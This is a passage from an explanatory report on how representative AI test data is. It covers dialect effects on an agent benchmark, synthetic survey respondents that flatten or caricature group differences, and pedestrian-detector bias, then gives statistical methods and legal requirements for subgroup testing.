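The agent, GPT-4o, dates from May 2024 and is far behind current models. Seshadri and colleagues chose it because it predates the test, so it cannot have seen the tasks in training. A newer agent might handle unfamiliar phrasing better, which would narrow the gap between dialects. Its developer would still need real AAVE speakers to test this, because the standard simulated customer's dialect cannot be varied.

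### Flattening and caricature in synthetic surveys

Language models also answer questionnaires in place of people. Market research firms such as Qualtrics and Toluna sell panels of synthetic respondents to customers who often want to compare groups. In this field, a "digital twin" is a language model that answers as a particular person, using that person's profile and earlier answers.

Two opposite errors can distort a comparison between groups. Flattening makes the groups look more alike than they are, and caricature exaggerates their differences. The figures below are invented and describe two groups of equal size.

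| Survey | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Gap | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 50% |
| Flattened | 52% | 48% | 4 points | 50% |
| Caricatured | 90% | 10% | 80 points | 50% |
| Reversed | 45% | 55% | −10 points | 50% |

The overall result is correct every time, so a company that validates its panel against national totals would detect none of these errors.

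Simulated respondents can match some groups much better than others. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) reviews an early experiment in which GPT-3 imitated American voters. Its answers correlated with real ones at 0.90 to 0.94 overall, but at about 0.02 among people who supported neither main party.

### Swapping the profiles

A synthetic panel may reproduce a known difference between groups yet capture little about the individuals in it. If a prompt says that someone is rich, a model can predict that this person owns shares without using any other information about them. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) introduces a test that separates the effect of such a label from the effect of the other information about the person.

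They used a 2019 Pew Research Center survey of 1,000 Americans on economic inequality, with 63 questions, and a 2023 survey of 1,513 Americans on national identity, with 27 questions. For each question, a language model received eight of a person's other answers and, in some versions, a profile of 15 details such as age, income, race and religion. It then gave a probability for each possible answer. The team tested eleven open models on both surveys and three commercial ones on the Pew survey.

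For comparison, they fitted an ordinary statistical model to other respondents' answers and gave it the same information. They counted a difference between two groups as real if it was at least 5 percentage points and statistically significant. The table shows how many of the 1,281 real differences in the Pew survey each approach reproduced.

| Information about each person | Median open language model | Statistical model |
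|---|---|---|
| Eight earlier answers | 23% | 42% |
| Eight answers and the person's own profile | 42% | 82% |
| Eight answers and a random other person's profile | 12% | 27% |

Across both surveys, the language models missed 55% of the real differences even with the right profile, mostly by making them too small. The typical simulated difference was about a fifth of its real size. For example, Black respondents were 20 points less likely than white respondents to call reducing economic inequality a low priority for the federal government. Seven of the eleven language models put the two groups within 5 points of each other, while the statistical model estimated a gap of 17 points.

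The last row of the table comes from the profile-swapping test, which paired each person's answers with someone else's profile. The median model reproduced 12% of the real differences when Wang and colleagues grouped its predictions by people's true attributes, and 36% when they grouped the same predictions by the profile in the prompt.

For example, people with household incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 percentage points more likely than those with $30,000 to $50,000 to own shares or similar investments outside a retirement account. In the swapped data, the median model produced a 51-point gap when people were grouped by the income shown in their prompts, but only a 2-point gap when they were grouped by their real income.

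A model cannot detect a false profile, so giving the label some weight is reasonable. The statistical model did this too, but it drew more on the person's own answers, which is why it kept more than twice as many of the true differences after the swap.

### Whose opinions go missing

The language models did far better on people's circumstances, such as their debts and savings, than on their attitudes, such as what they think the government should do.

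| Share of real differences reproduced | Circumstances | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Median language model, all differences | 76% | 22% |
| Statistical model, all differences | 92% | 77% |
| Median language model, differences of 20 points or more | 92% | 34% |
| Statistical model, differences of 20 points or more | 99% | 94% |

A likely explanation is that age, income and education are good predictors of whether someone has a mortgage or savings, while opinions vary widely within every group. The statistical model's results show that enough information was available to recover most of the differences in attitudes. The split was exploratory because the researchers sorted the questions by their wording.

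The models were least accurate in reproducing differences by religion and ethnic origin. In the Pew survey, the median model reproduced 63% of the typical size of differences in circumstances between religious groups, but none of the typical size of differences in attitudes. Some differences changed direction. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate income in retirement, but in seven models atheists were more likely to say so. In the survey on national identity, almost half of the clear differences that the models produced between ethnic origins were in the wrong direction.

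Larger models did better but were still far behind the statistical model. The best open model, Gemma 4 31B, reproduced 60% of the differences in the Pew survey and GPT-6.1 Terra reproduced 59%, compared with 82% for the statistical model. These figures may overstate how well small groups would be represented, because each comparison required at least 30 people per group, which excluded most intersectional groups.

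Adding profiles also makes respondents easier to identify. Four demographic details uniquely identified 0.1% of the Pew respondents in the public data, the eight answers alone identified 18%, and the two together identified 90%. Members of religious and ethnic minorities give up sensitive information, yet the model still misstates their views. A company that needs only national totals gains little from including the profiles. With the open models, a randomly chosen census record improved those totals about as much as the person's own details did, and neither made them accurate.

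### Why other studies find exaggeration

Several other studies from 2026 report the opposite error. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested four language models on US social attitudes and on values in 63 countries, and measured how much of the variation in answers comes from differences between groups. Political views account for about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but accounted for up to about 67% in the simulated answers.

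Such errors could lead to poor decisions. Chen and colleagues used the simulated answers to choose which group a campaign should target. The models exaggerated the gaps between groups by a factor of two to four, and the choice was wrong in 50% to 72% of cases. Larger models exaggerated the gaps at least as much as the smallest one. A table of the most common answer for each demographic group predicted individuals' values 11 to 22 percentage points more accurately than the language models did.

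Pew's own experiment with digital twins supports the same conclusion. The twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). Errors were especially common for Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*).

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers describe the simulated people. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, asked the same models to answer as people from different countries, using three kinds of description. They measured how far each country's simulated answers were from the average of all the countries, and divided the result by the same figure for real people. A score of 100% means that the differences between countries have the right overall size. Lower scores mean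 the differences are too small (flattening), and higher scores mean they are too large (caricature). The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on questions about values in six countries. The distance in the last column runs from 0, for a perfect match with each country's real answers, to 1.

| Description in the prompt | Size of differences between countries | Distance from real answers |
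|---|---|---|
| Country of birth and residence only | 439% | 0.247 |
| Short persona assigned to a country and expanded | 61% | 0.123 |
| Detailed persona with traits drawn from a fixed list | 27% | 0.085 |

When given only a country, the model exaggerated what was distinctive about it. Detailed personas instead made countries look more alike, perhaps because their traits came from the same list for every country, so the simulated Kenyans and Germans had similar personalities and beliefs. A researcher who chose the method with the smallest distance would have picked the one that reduced differences between countries the most. Replacing each country's real answers with the average of all six would add an error less than a tenth as large as a typical model's. Standard fidelity scores therefore provide very little information about whether a simulation preserves differences between countries.

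The choice of labels matters too. Chen and colleagues included political views and party in their American prompts, and Pew compared its twins by party. Wang and colleagues' profiles included neither political views nor party, so their models could not caricature Republicans and Democrats.

Researchers also differ in how they turn a model's output into answers. Suppose a model assigns each member of group A a 60% chance of agreeing and each member of group B a 40% chance. Averaging these probabilities gives a gap of 20 points. If each simulated person instead gives the single most likely answer, everyone in A agrees and everyone in B disagrees, so the gap becomes 100 points. Wang and colleagues averaged probabilities. They suggest that collecting one answer per person, as Pew did, may enlarge small differences. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues also asked for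 probabilities in one version of their test and still found exaggeration.

The studies also measure different things. Wang and colleagues looked only at pairs of groups that really differ, so their main measure could not detect differences that exist only in a model's answers. For example, if two groups in a survey differ by 20 points on pensions and 1 point on banks, a model might give gaps of 4 points and 40 points. A study of real differences would correctly record flattening on pensions, and a study of all questions would correctly find a huge exaggeration on banks. A model that relies on stereotypes can easily make both errors, because a stereotype may exaggerate a small difference or miss a large one.

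The direction of the errors also depends on the model. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) had about 8,000 simulated Koreans per model answer questions about their use of digital services. Gemini's errors followed a stereotype about age, while those of EXAONE, a Korean model, were more consistent with a general tendency to agree. Excluding teenagers, whom the panel did not represent properly, the difference between the most overestimated and most underestimated groups was 39.5 percentage points for Gemini and 31.2 for EXAONE. A correction that works for one model could therefore increase another's errors.

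Giving a model more information about each person has had limited success as a remedy. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared digital twins with the people they simulate on 164 outcomes across 19 studies. The twins could draw on hundreds of each person's earlier answers, but Tigre and Souto report a correlation of only 0.20 between a twin's answers and the person's, and list stereotyping among the twins' systematic errors.

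### The wrong people or the wrong answers

A synthetic panel can contain the wrong mix of people, or it can contain the right people and give them the wrong answers. Tigre and Souto stress that these errors need different remedies. Suppose 10% of a company's customers are over 75. Of these, 30% would buy a new product, compared with 60% of younger customers, so the true demand is

0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 60% = 57%.

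If only 2% of the synthetic customers are over 75 but all of them answer realistically, the panel predicts 59.4%. Giving the older customers five times as much weight, and the younger ones slightly less, restores the correct 57%. But if the model also makes 50% of the older customers want the product, the corrected mix gives 59%. That total is 2 points too high, but the estimate for people over 75 is 20 points too high. Changing the mix cannot fix that error, so the company would need answers from real older customers.

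### Virtual pedestrians

A driving simulator has a catalogue of three-dimensional figures, each with a body, clothes and a set of movements. Developers place these figures in a virtual street and test whether a car's software detects them. This method is useful for studying bias because a researcher can replace an adult with a child, or change a figure's skin colour, without changing the street, the light or the figure's position. In photographs of real streets, these details vary together.

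A 2024 experiment in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, found that detectors did worse on children than on adults but showed no marked effect of skin tone. However, only the figures' faces and hands were exposed, which left the detectors very little skin to react to. An adult's head is about an eighth of their height, so a figure 80 pixels tall has a face only about 10 pixels high. The skin-tone result may hold for people in winter coats, but it is weak evidence about people in shorts and T-shirts.

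Li, Chen and colleagues, in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pedestrian detectors on real street images and also found that they missed children more often than adults, by about 20 percentage points. Size is one plausible reason. A child 1.1 metres tall looks as tall at 31 metres as a 1.75-metre adult does at 50 metres. If a detector can only detect people above a certain height in the image, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would detect the child about 1.3 seconds later than the adult.

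The evidence on skin tone conflicts. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) found that detectors were about 5 percentage points less accurate for pedestrians with darker skin in a large collection of American street images. Differences in the time of day and in how much of each person was visible did not explain the gap. Real images include bare arms and legs, poor lighting and the limitations of real cameras, all of which could create an effect that the simulator lacked. But people judged skin tone from small and sometimes blurred images, and the groups may still have differed in other ways. The two results also come from different detectors. A better simulator test would vary clothing, lighting and camera quality together with skin tone, then check a sample of the results on real images.

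Some people may be missing from the catalogue. Software that often fails to detect a child in the catalogue gets a lower score, but its score is unaffected by people it is never tested on. A catalogue might include adults of several skin tones and both sexes, but nobody who is very short or very large, and nobody with a wheelchair, walking frame, crutches, white cane or guide dog. Mobility aids can hide a person's legs or change their outline, so good results for people without them may not carry over to people who use them.

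Movement matters as much as appearance, because a car has to predict where a person will go next. Crossing a 12-metre road takes 10 seconds at 1.2 metres a second and 15 seconds at 0.8. If every simulated pedestrian walks at the faster speed, the test never shows whether the car will wait the extra 5 seconds. Adding a wheelchair to the catalogue would help little if it moved like a person walking. Real wheelchair users may slow down at a kerb, take a longer route to reach a ramp, or turn before moving off.

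Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, told a well-known story about self-driving cars in a 2018 essay, *Sidewalk Toronto and Why Smarter is Not Better*. Treviranus had tested several models for guiding these cars through intersections, using the example of a friend who moves her wheelchair backwards by pushing with her feet. All of the models would have driven on and hit her. The developers then trained the models on more examples of people in wheelchairs. When Treviranus tested them again, they gave the same result with greater confidence.

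This anecdote cannot show how common such failures are or whether current cars would make them, because the essay does not name the models or give enough detail for anyone to repeat the test. But the reported outcome is plausible. Suppose a model's training data contains 10 wheelchair users, all of whom moved in the direction they were facing. A simple statistical rule, (number of cases + 1) ÷ (number of cases + 2), puts the chance that the next one will do the same at about 92%. With 1,000 such cases, the chance rises to 99.9%. More data about typical wheelchair users would then raise the probability the model assigns to the woman moving out of the car's path when she is moving into it.

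Developers can safely test for this failure in a simulator, but they first have to know that some people travel backwards, and wheelchair users are the obvious people to ask.

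## How to check whether a performance test is representative

A performance test is representative if its results hold for the people the system will serve. A developer can check this in six steps:

1. Define the target population, meaning the people on whom the system will be used, and the groups within it.
2. Compare the make-up of the test with that population, including intersectional groups.
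3. Check that the test covers the range of conditions in each group.
4. Report a score and an interval for each group.
5. If some cases are synthetic, compare synthetic and real results within each group.
6. Weight the overall score to match the target population.

A hypothetical diagnostic system is right for 92% of patients in group A and 80% of those in group B, who make up 2% of all patients.

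### Define the population first

The target population often differs from the national population. A kidney clinic's patients, for example, are referred by other doctors and tend to be older and sicker than their neighbours. The developer should write down where the system will be used, which groups matter there, and where the population figures come from. People from those groups can point out cases the developer has overlooked, such as wheelchair users who travel backwards.

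Choosing which groups to compare before seeing any results is safer, because gaps can appear by chance. If a system works equally well for everyone and the developer runs 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" gap is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Bi and colleagues note that small groups are "both hard to estimate and easy to discover by chance". A developer who finds an unexpected gap should check it on new cases before acting on it.

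### Compare the make-up of the test

Checking one attribute at a time can miss a serious imbalance. The shares below are invented.

| Group | Target population | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 25% | 45% |
| Older women | 25% | 5% |
| Younger men | 25% | 5% |
| Older men | 25% | 45% |

Half of the test cases are women and half are older people, as in the population. The total variation distance between the test and the population is therefore 0 for sex and 0 for age, but it is 0.40 for the two combined, because the test has only a fifth as many older women as it should. Checking fairness one attribute at a time has the same weakness. Souligne and colleagues warn that it can miss inequities between intersectional groups.

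Small differences in make-up may be due to chance. A random sample of 1,000 patients should include 20 from group B on average, but anything from 11 to 29 would be unremarkable. A measure such as log disparity shows how far a group falls short relative to its expected share. A difference in percentage points tends to hide this shortfall when the group is small.

A test that matches each group's share of the population can give the right overall score but include too few people from a small group to measure the system's accuracy for that group precisely. If the test has 20 patients from group B and the system is right for 16 of them, its measured accuracy is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. The system could be almost as accurate for group B as for group A, or it could be wrong for about two in five group B patients. Smaller subgroups are even harder to assess.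 If a quarter of group B are older women, the test includes only five of them.

### Check the conditions within each group

A test can include a group in the right numbers but only as mild cases, well-lit photographs or easy requests. A table with groups as rows and conditions as columns shows which combinations are missing.

Testing performance on rare conditions in small groups takes a very large random sample. If 5% of group B has an unusual symptom, a random sample of 60 patients from the group has a 95% chance of including at least one person with it, but one person is not enough to measure accuracy. Getting 50 such people would take about 1,000 patients from group B, or 50,000 random patients overall if group B makes up 2% of patients. Developers usually have to look for these cases deliberately. They can also simulate them, but should then report the simulated results separately.

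Some conditions, but not all, should be spread evenly across groups. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* gives the example of tissue slides, where the type of scanner should not depend on the patient's age, although diagnoses may. It adds that developers need a good estimate of the target population to check a whole test set, but can check a subset against the rest of the set.

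The conditions under which images are taken can also correlate with the diagnosis. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes skin cancer images from two clinics that used different cameras. One clinic mainly treated high-risk patients, and one regularly placed a ruler in its photographs. A model trained on these images could learn that a ruler means cancer. If the test images come from the same clinics, this shortcut also works in the test, so the score is high even though the model may fail on photographs without a ruler.

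Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, present G-AUDIT, a tool that looks for such shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a model. The team came from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the journal *npj Digital Medicine* has since published the work. G-AUDIT gives each attribute two scores:

- Utility is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis.
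- Detectability is how well a model can work out the attribute from the image or record itself.

An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut. The table shows some results for 25,331 skin images from the ISIC archive.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
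| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An image's height has nothing to do with cancer, but it can indicate which camera or clinic produced the image. To estimate the possible harm, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images, linked it to the diagnosis about as strongly as attributes such as height were, and reversed the link in the test images. In this worst case, AUROC fell by about 0.2.

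G-AUDIT covers only part of this step because it does not compare a data set with a target population. A utility of zero for skin colour means that knowing a patient's skin colour gave almost no information about the diagnosis. A data set could get the same score if only 10 of its 10,000 images showed dark skin. In a separate analysis of intensive care records, the team combined or dropped some categories with fewer than 100 patients, so the method may not be able to assess the smallest groups.

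A low score for race does not rule out unequal results. In two of three tasks on doctors' notes, medical specialty predicted the label better than race or sex did. But about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black and all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat groups differently.

### Report each group with its interval

The 95% confidence interval for a group's accuracy extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured figure. At 90% accuracy, that is about plus or minus 8 percentage points with 50 cases and 3 points with 385.

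This rule fails for very small groups. If a system is right in 18 of 20 cases, the rule gives an interval from 77% to 103%, but accuracy can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 70% to 97%.

A perfect score needs a confidence interval too. A system that fails in 5% of cases has a 4.6% chance of getting through 60 cases without a failure, so a perfect score on 60 cases is compatible with a failure rate of about 5%. When a test finds no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of cases.

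Finding a gap between two groups takes more cases than measuring one group. Power is the chance that a test detects a gap that really exists. If the groups' true accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the number of cases needed from each group for 80% power at the 5% significance level is about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| True accuracies | Cases from each group | Random records needed if one group is 2% of the population |
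|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 59 | 3,000 |
| 90% and 80% | 196 | 9,800 |
| 90% and 85% | 680 | 34,000 |
| 90% and 88% | 3,840 | 192,000 |

The last column somewhat overstates how many random records are needed. A random sample of 34,000 would contain over 33,000 people from the larger group, so that group's score would be almost exact. About 400 people from the small group would then be enough to detect the difference between 90% and 85%, and a random sample of 20,000 would contain that many. Deliberately recruiting 680 people from each group takes far fewer people, only 1,360 in total.

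With 50 cases from each group, a test would detect this five-point gap only about 12% of the time. A developer who reports "no significant difference" after such a test has learned very little, and should publish the interval for the gap so that readers can see how uncertain the result is.

Some measures use only part of the test data. The true positive rate, one of the two rates that equalised odds compares, depends only on the sick patients. Measuring a true positive rate of 90% to within 3 points takes 385 sick patients. If 20% of a group is sick, that means testing 1,925 members of the group. If the group makes up 2% of the population, it takes about 96,000 random records to include that many.

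All these formulas assume that the cases are independent. Several images of one patient are not. If a test has 400 images from 20 patients, and the correlation between results for the same patient is 0.5, the effective number of cases is

400 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 38.

Statisticians sometimes stabilise the scores of small groups by partial pooling, which moves each group's score towards the overall average. Bi and colleagues explain that it moves noisy estimates the most. Suppose a system is right for 72% of 25 patients from a group and 90% of patients overall, and that true accuracies typically vary between groups by about 5 points. The measured 72% has a standard error of about 9 points, so its weight is 5² / (5² + 9²), or 24%, and the pooled estimate is about 86%. That estimate is reasonable if the group is like the others, but if its true accuracy is 72%, pooling hides most of the gap. A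 fairness report should therefore also show the unpooled score.

### Compare synthetic and real results in each group

When part of the test is synthetic, the developer needs an anchor sample from each group, meaning real cases with reliable labels. Suppose the system scores 90% on synthetic cases from group B and gets 41 of 50 real ones right, or 82%. The synthetic score looks 8 points too high, but with only 50 real cases, the true bias could be anywhere from about −3 to +19 points. The difference is not statistically significant, but that does not prove the synthetic cases are accurate.

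Matching averages can also mislead, as they did when simulated customers' errors on easy and hard tasks cancelled out. Where there are enough cases, the developer should compare results within each level of difficulty or each condition. A good match for group A is weak evidence of a good match for group B, because generators often copy small groups less accurately. Intervals from methods such as 3S Testing need the same check, because they do not account for faults that all the generators share.

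At 90% accuracy, this kind of validation takes about 385 real cases to measure the synthetic bias to within 3 points, and a developer who has that many can measure the group's accuracy directly. The synthetic cases are then mainly useful for conditions that are still too rare in the real data, or for testing later versions of the system without labelling new cases each time. However, a new version may react differently to the generator's faults, particularly if the developer trained it on the generator's output.

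### Correcting many model-made labels with a few real ones

Often the inputs are real and plentiful but reliable labels are scarce. A hospital may have thousands of scans from a group but only enough specialist time to label a hundred. Another AI model can label the rest, but it makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the few real labels to estimate and remove the error in the many model-made ones:

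estimated accuracy = (accuracy on N cases, using model-made labels) + (average correction on n other cases that have both kinds of label)

For each of these n cases, the correction is +1 if the tested system is right by the real label but wrong by the model-made one, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 if the two labels agree about whether the system is right. The standard error is

√(variance of the model-based scores / N + variance of the corrections / n).

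Suppose group B has 2,000 scans with model-made labels, and the system's answers match 88% of those labels. Specialists label another 100 scans chosen at random from the same group. On 8 of these, the system's answer matches the model-made label but not the specialist's. On 1, the reverse is true. The average correction is (1 − 8) / 100, or −7 percentage points, so the corrected accuracy estimate is 81%.

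| Method | Estimate for group B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model-made labels only | 88% | ±1.4 points |
| 100 specialist labels only | 80% | ±7.8 points |
| Both, with the correction | 81% | ±5.9 points |

The first interval is the narrowest, but it doesn't contain the true accuracy if that is 80%. The corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 170 specialist labels, so with the 2,000 extra scans the hospital needed about 70 fewer labels.

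Poor model-made labels do not bias the corrected estimate, but they widen its interval. In this example, if the two kinds of label disagreed in more than about 16% of cases about whether the system was right, using the specialist labels alone would generally be better. Later versions of the method avoid this problem by giving the model-made labels less weight when they are less useful.

The specialist labels have to come from the same group because the labelling model may make different mistakes in different groups. Suppose it overstates accuracy by 1 point in group A and 7 points in group B. If the hospital drew its labelled scans at random from all patients, 98% of them would come from group A, and the average correction would be

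0.98 × (−1) + 0.02 × (−7) = −1.1 points.

Applying this correction to group B gives 86.9% instead of 81%. With thousands of labelled scans, the interval would be narrow but still wrong. The labelled scans must also be a random sample of the group's scans, because the correction will be too small if specialists label only the clear ones.

### When the inputs are synthetic too

This correction removes errors in the labels, not errors in the inputs. If the 2,000 scans are synthetic, their score can be wrong even when every label is right, because they may include too few unusual patients. Two differences then separate the synthetic score from the true accuracy:

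synthetic score − true accuracy = (synthetic score − model-labelled score on real scans) + (model-labelled score on real scans − true accuracy)

The usual correction estimates only the second difference. If the developer tries to correct for both by comparing the synthetic score with the results on the 100 real scans, the synthetic score cancels out and adds no information. Suppose the system scores 90% on the synthetic scans and 80% on the real ones. The correction is −10 points, so the corrected estimate is 80%, which is the real score with the same wide interval.

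Synthetic patients can add to a performance test if the developer pairs some of them with real patients. Suppose the developer has 100 real patients from a minority group. For each one, the developer generates a synthetic patient with the same age, symptoms and diagnosis, and then generates 2,000 more in the same way from the profiles of 2,000 other people in the group. The developer measures how the system's results differ between the real patients and their synthetic counterparts, and uses that difference to correct the results on the 2,000.

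Suppose the system is right for 90 of the 100 paired synthetic patients and 80 of the real ones, and the results differ in 14 pairs. If it scores 91% on the 2,000 unpaired synthetic patients, the corrected estimate is 81%, plus or minus about 7.2 points. With the 100 real patients alone, the margin was 7.8 points. The gain is small because the system's result on a synthetic patient only moderately helps predict its result on the matching real one. A more faithful generator would increase the gain. The profiles also have to be representative of the group, because the method cannot correct for kinds of people who are missing from them.

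### Weight the overall score

A good test often deliberately overrepresents small groups, because sampling them in proportion to their population share would give too few cases to measure accuracy for them reliably. The overall score should then be the average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the target population.

If half of the 1,000 test patients come from group B, the unweighted score is 86%. The weighted score is 0.98 × 92% + 0.02 × 80% = 91.8%, which is correct for the target population.

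This costs surprisingly little precision.

| Patients from group B, out of 1,000 | Interval for group B | Interval for the weighted overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±18 points | ±1.7 points |
| 200 | ±5.5 points | ±1.8 points |
| 500 | ±3.5 points | ±2.3 points |

Testing 200 patients from group B instead of 20 makes the group's interval less than a third as wide and barely affects the overall score, so it is nearly always worth doing on a fixed budget.

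Weighting works much less well when a group is underrepresented in the test. If a group is 20% of the population but supplies only 10 of 1,000 test cases, each of those cases gets a weight of 20. The usual approximation for the effective number of cases is (Σ weights)² / Σ (weights²), which here is about 215. A few unusual people in the group can then move the overall score noticeably. If the test has nobody from a group, weighting can't correct for that.

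The same kind of weighting can correct for differences in the share of people who are ill. Suppose a system detects 80% of sick patients and correctly clears 95% of healthy ones. It gives the right answer for 87.5% of people in a test where half are ill, but for 93.5% in a population where 10% are ill. This correction assumes that the sick patients in the test are as easy to diagnose as those in the population, which may be false if the test cases came from a specialist hospital.

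A weighted score still hides small groups, so it should appear alongside the group results, not in place of them.

### When nobody has recorded the groups

None of these steps is possible if the developer does not know who belongs to which group. A bank may hold its customers' savings, occupation and loan outcomes but not their race. An outside auditor may have even less. *Beyond Internal Data* tries to fill the gap by joining the bank's records to a second data set, such as a census, that contains occupation and race. Occupation is the overlapping variable. The simplest version of the method generates each synthetic customer in three steps:

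1. Draw an occupation.
2. Draw savings and a loan outcome from the bank's customers with that occupation.
3. Draw a race from the people in the census with that occupation.

In symbols,

p(savings, outcome, occupation, race) = p(occupation) × p(savings, outcome | occupation) × p(race | occupation).

The formula assumes that among people with the same occupation, race has no connection with savings or loan outcomes. This strong assumption can erase the inequality that the test is meant to detect. Suppose two racial groups, A and B, are the same size and have the same mix of occupations, but group B has less savings. The bank's system approves 70% of group A and 50% of group B in every occupation. In the joined data, savings no longer depend on race, so the system approves 60% of both groups and the 20-point gap disappears. Data joined this way can show only the part of a gap that comes from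 differences in occupation.

A second assumption is that both data sets describe the same population. If the bank's teachers are mostly young and white, the racial mix of all the country's teachers is the wrong one to use.

The published results are good, but the experiments made both assumptions easier to meet. The researchers split the columns of complete data sets in two, so both halves described the same people. In one split of US census records, the overlapping variable was a person's relationship to others in the household. Its values include "husband" and "wife", which reveal sex almost directly. The joined data scored 0.993 for similarity to the real data, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.935 for CTGAN, which was trained on the complete records. Each protected attribute also had only two groups, such as white and non-white, so the results do not cover small ethnic groups.

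A bank could test the assumptions by asking a random sample of customers for their race and comparing the gap in that sample with the gap in the joined data. Some customers will decline, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. With a few hundred answers, the bank could still tell whether the joined data had missed a 20-point gap.

### What the law and official guidance require

The European Union will legally require representative test data for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and in medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 10* text of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026, requires training and test data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data's statistical properties must suit the groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used. Developers may meet these conditions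 with a combination of data sets, so a separate, larger sample from a small group can count toward them.

The data must also reflect the place and setting where the system will operate. Developers have to look for biases, particularly where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, and identify gaps in the data and how to fill them. For systems built without training on data, these rules apply only to the test data.

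Article 10 sets no minimum number of cases. Technical standards could make "sufficiently representative" more precise, but the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, and it covers quality management. Until others are published, a developer could argue that 20 patients are enough for a group that makes up 2% of the population, because the group makes up the same share of the test data. The requirement for suitable statistical properties gives a regulator grounds to disagree.

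The amendment also postponed the rules until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Testing by group often requires sensitive personal data. EU law gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, among others, but not to data on age or sex. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the rules on using specially protected data to detect and correct bias from Article 10 into a new Article 4a. Developers of high-risk systems may use such data for this purpose only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", would not be effective. They must keep the data secure, not let other parties access them, delete them once the bias is corrected, and record why no other data would have worked.

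The Commission had proposed a test of simple necessity, but lawmakers restored the strict one (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The new article also extends the permission to companies and public bodies that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems, but it does not require these added groups to look for bias.

Putting synthetic data first protects people's privacy, but a developer can find out whether a synthetic test works for an ethnic minority only by comparing it with real results from that minority, which means using the sensitive data. The word "effectively" in the law would give the developer a good argument for using a small, well-protected real sample, because a synthetic test that nobody has checked against real people from the group has not been shown to detect bias effectively. No court has settled whether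 that argument succeeds.

The US FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that manufacturers test AI-enabled medical devices on data that represent the intended patients and report performance for subgroups. FDA guidance is not legally binding.

The STANDING Together recommendations are voluntary too. They draw on the views of more than 350 experts in 58 countries, according to AuntMinnie's *Recommendations address AI bias, data transparency*. Souligne and colleagues write that, under the recommendations, people who use health data should evaluate a model in the groups that matter in its setting, identify any groups for which it performs differently, and report any method they used to change its performance across groups. The recommendations do not specify how to choose among those methods.

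An August 2026 report in *PLOS Digital Health* found that 62% of studies of AI medical devices used small, homogeneous groups, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. These studies often left out children, pregnant women and people who do not speak English. Experts recommended studies of at least 500 patients before a device is cleared and trials of more than 2,000 afterwards. Both would be a clear improvement, but if patients enrolled in proportion to the population, a group that makes up 2% of it would supply about 10 people to the first study and 40 to the second. If a device were 90% accurate for that group, testing it on 40 people would give a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 9 percentage points, so the studies would also need recruitment targets for small groups.
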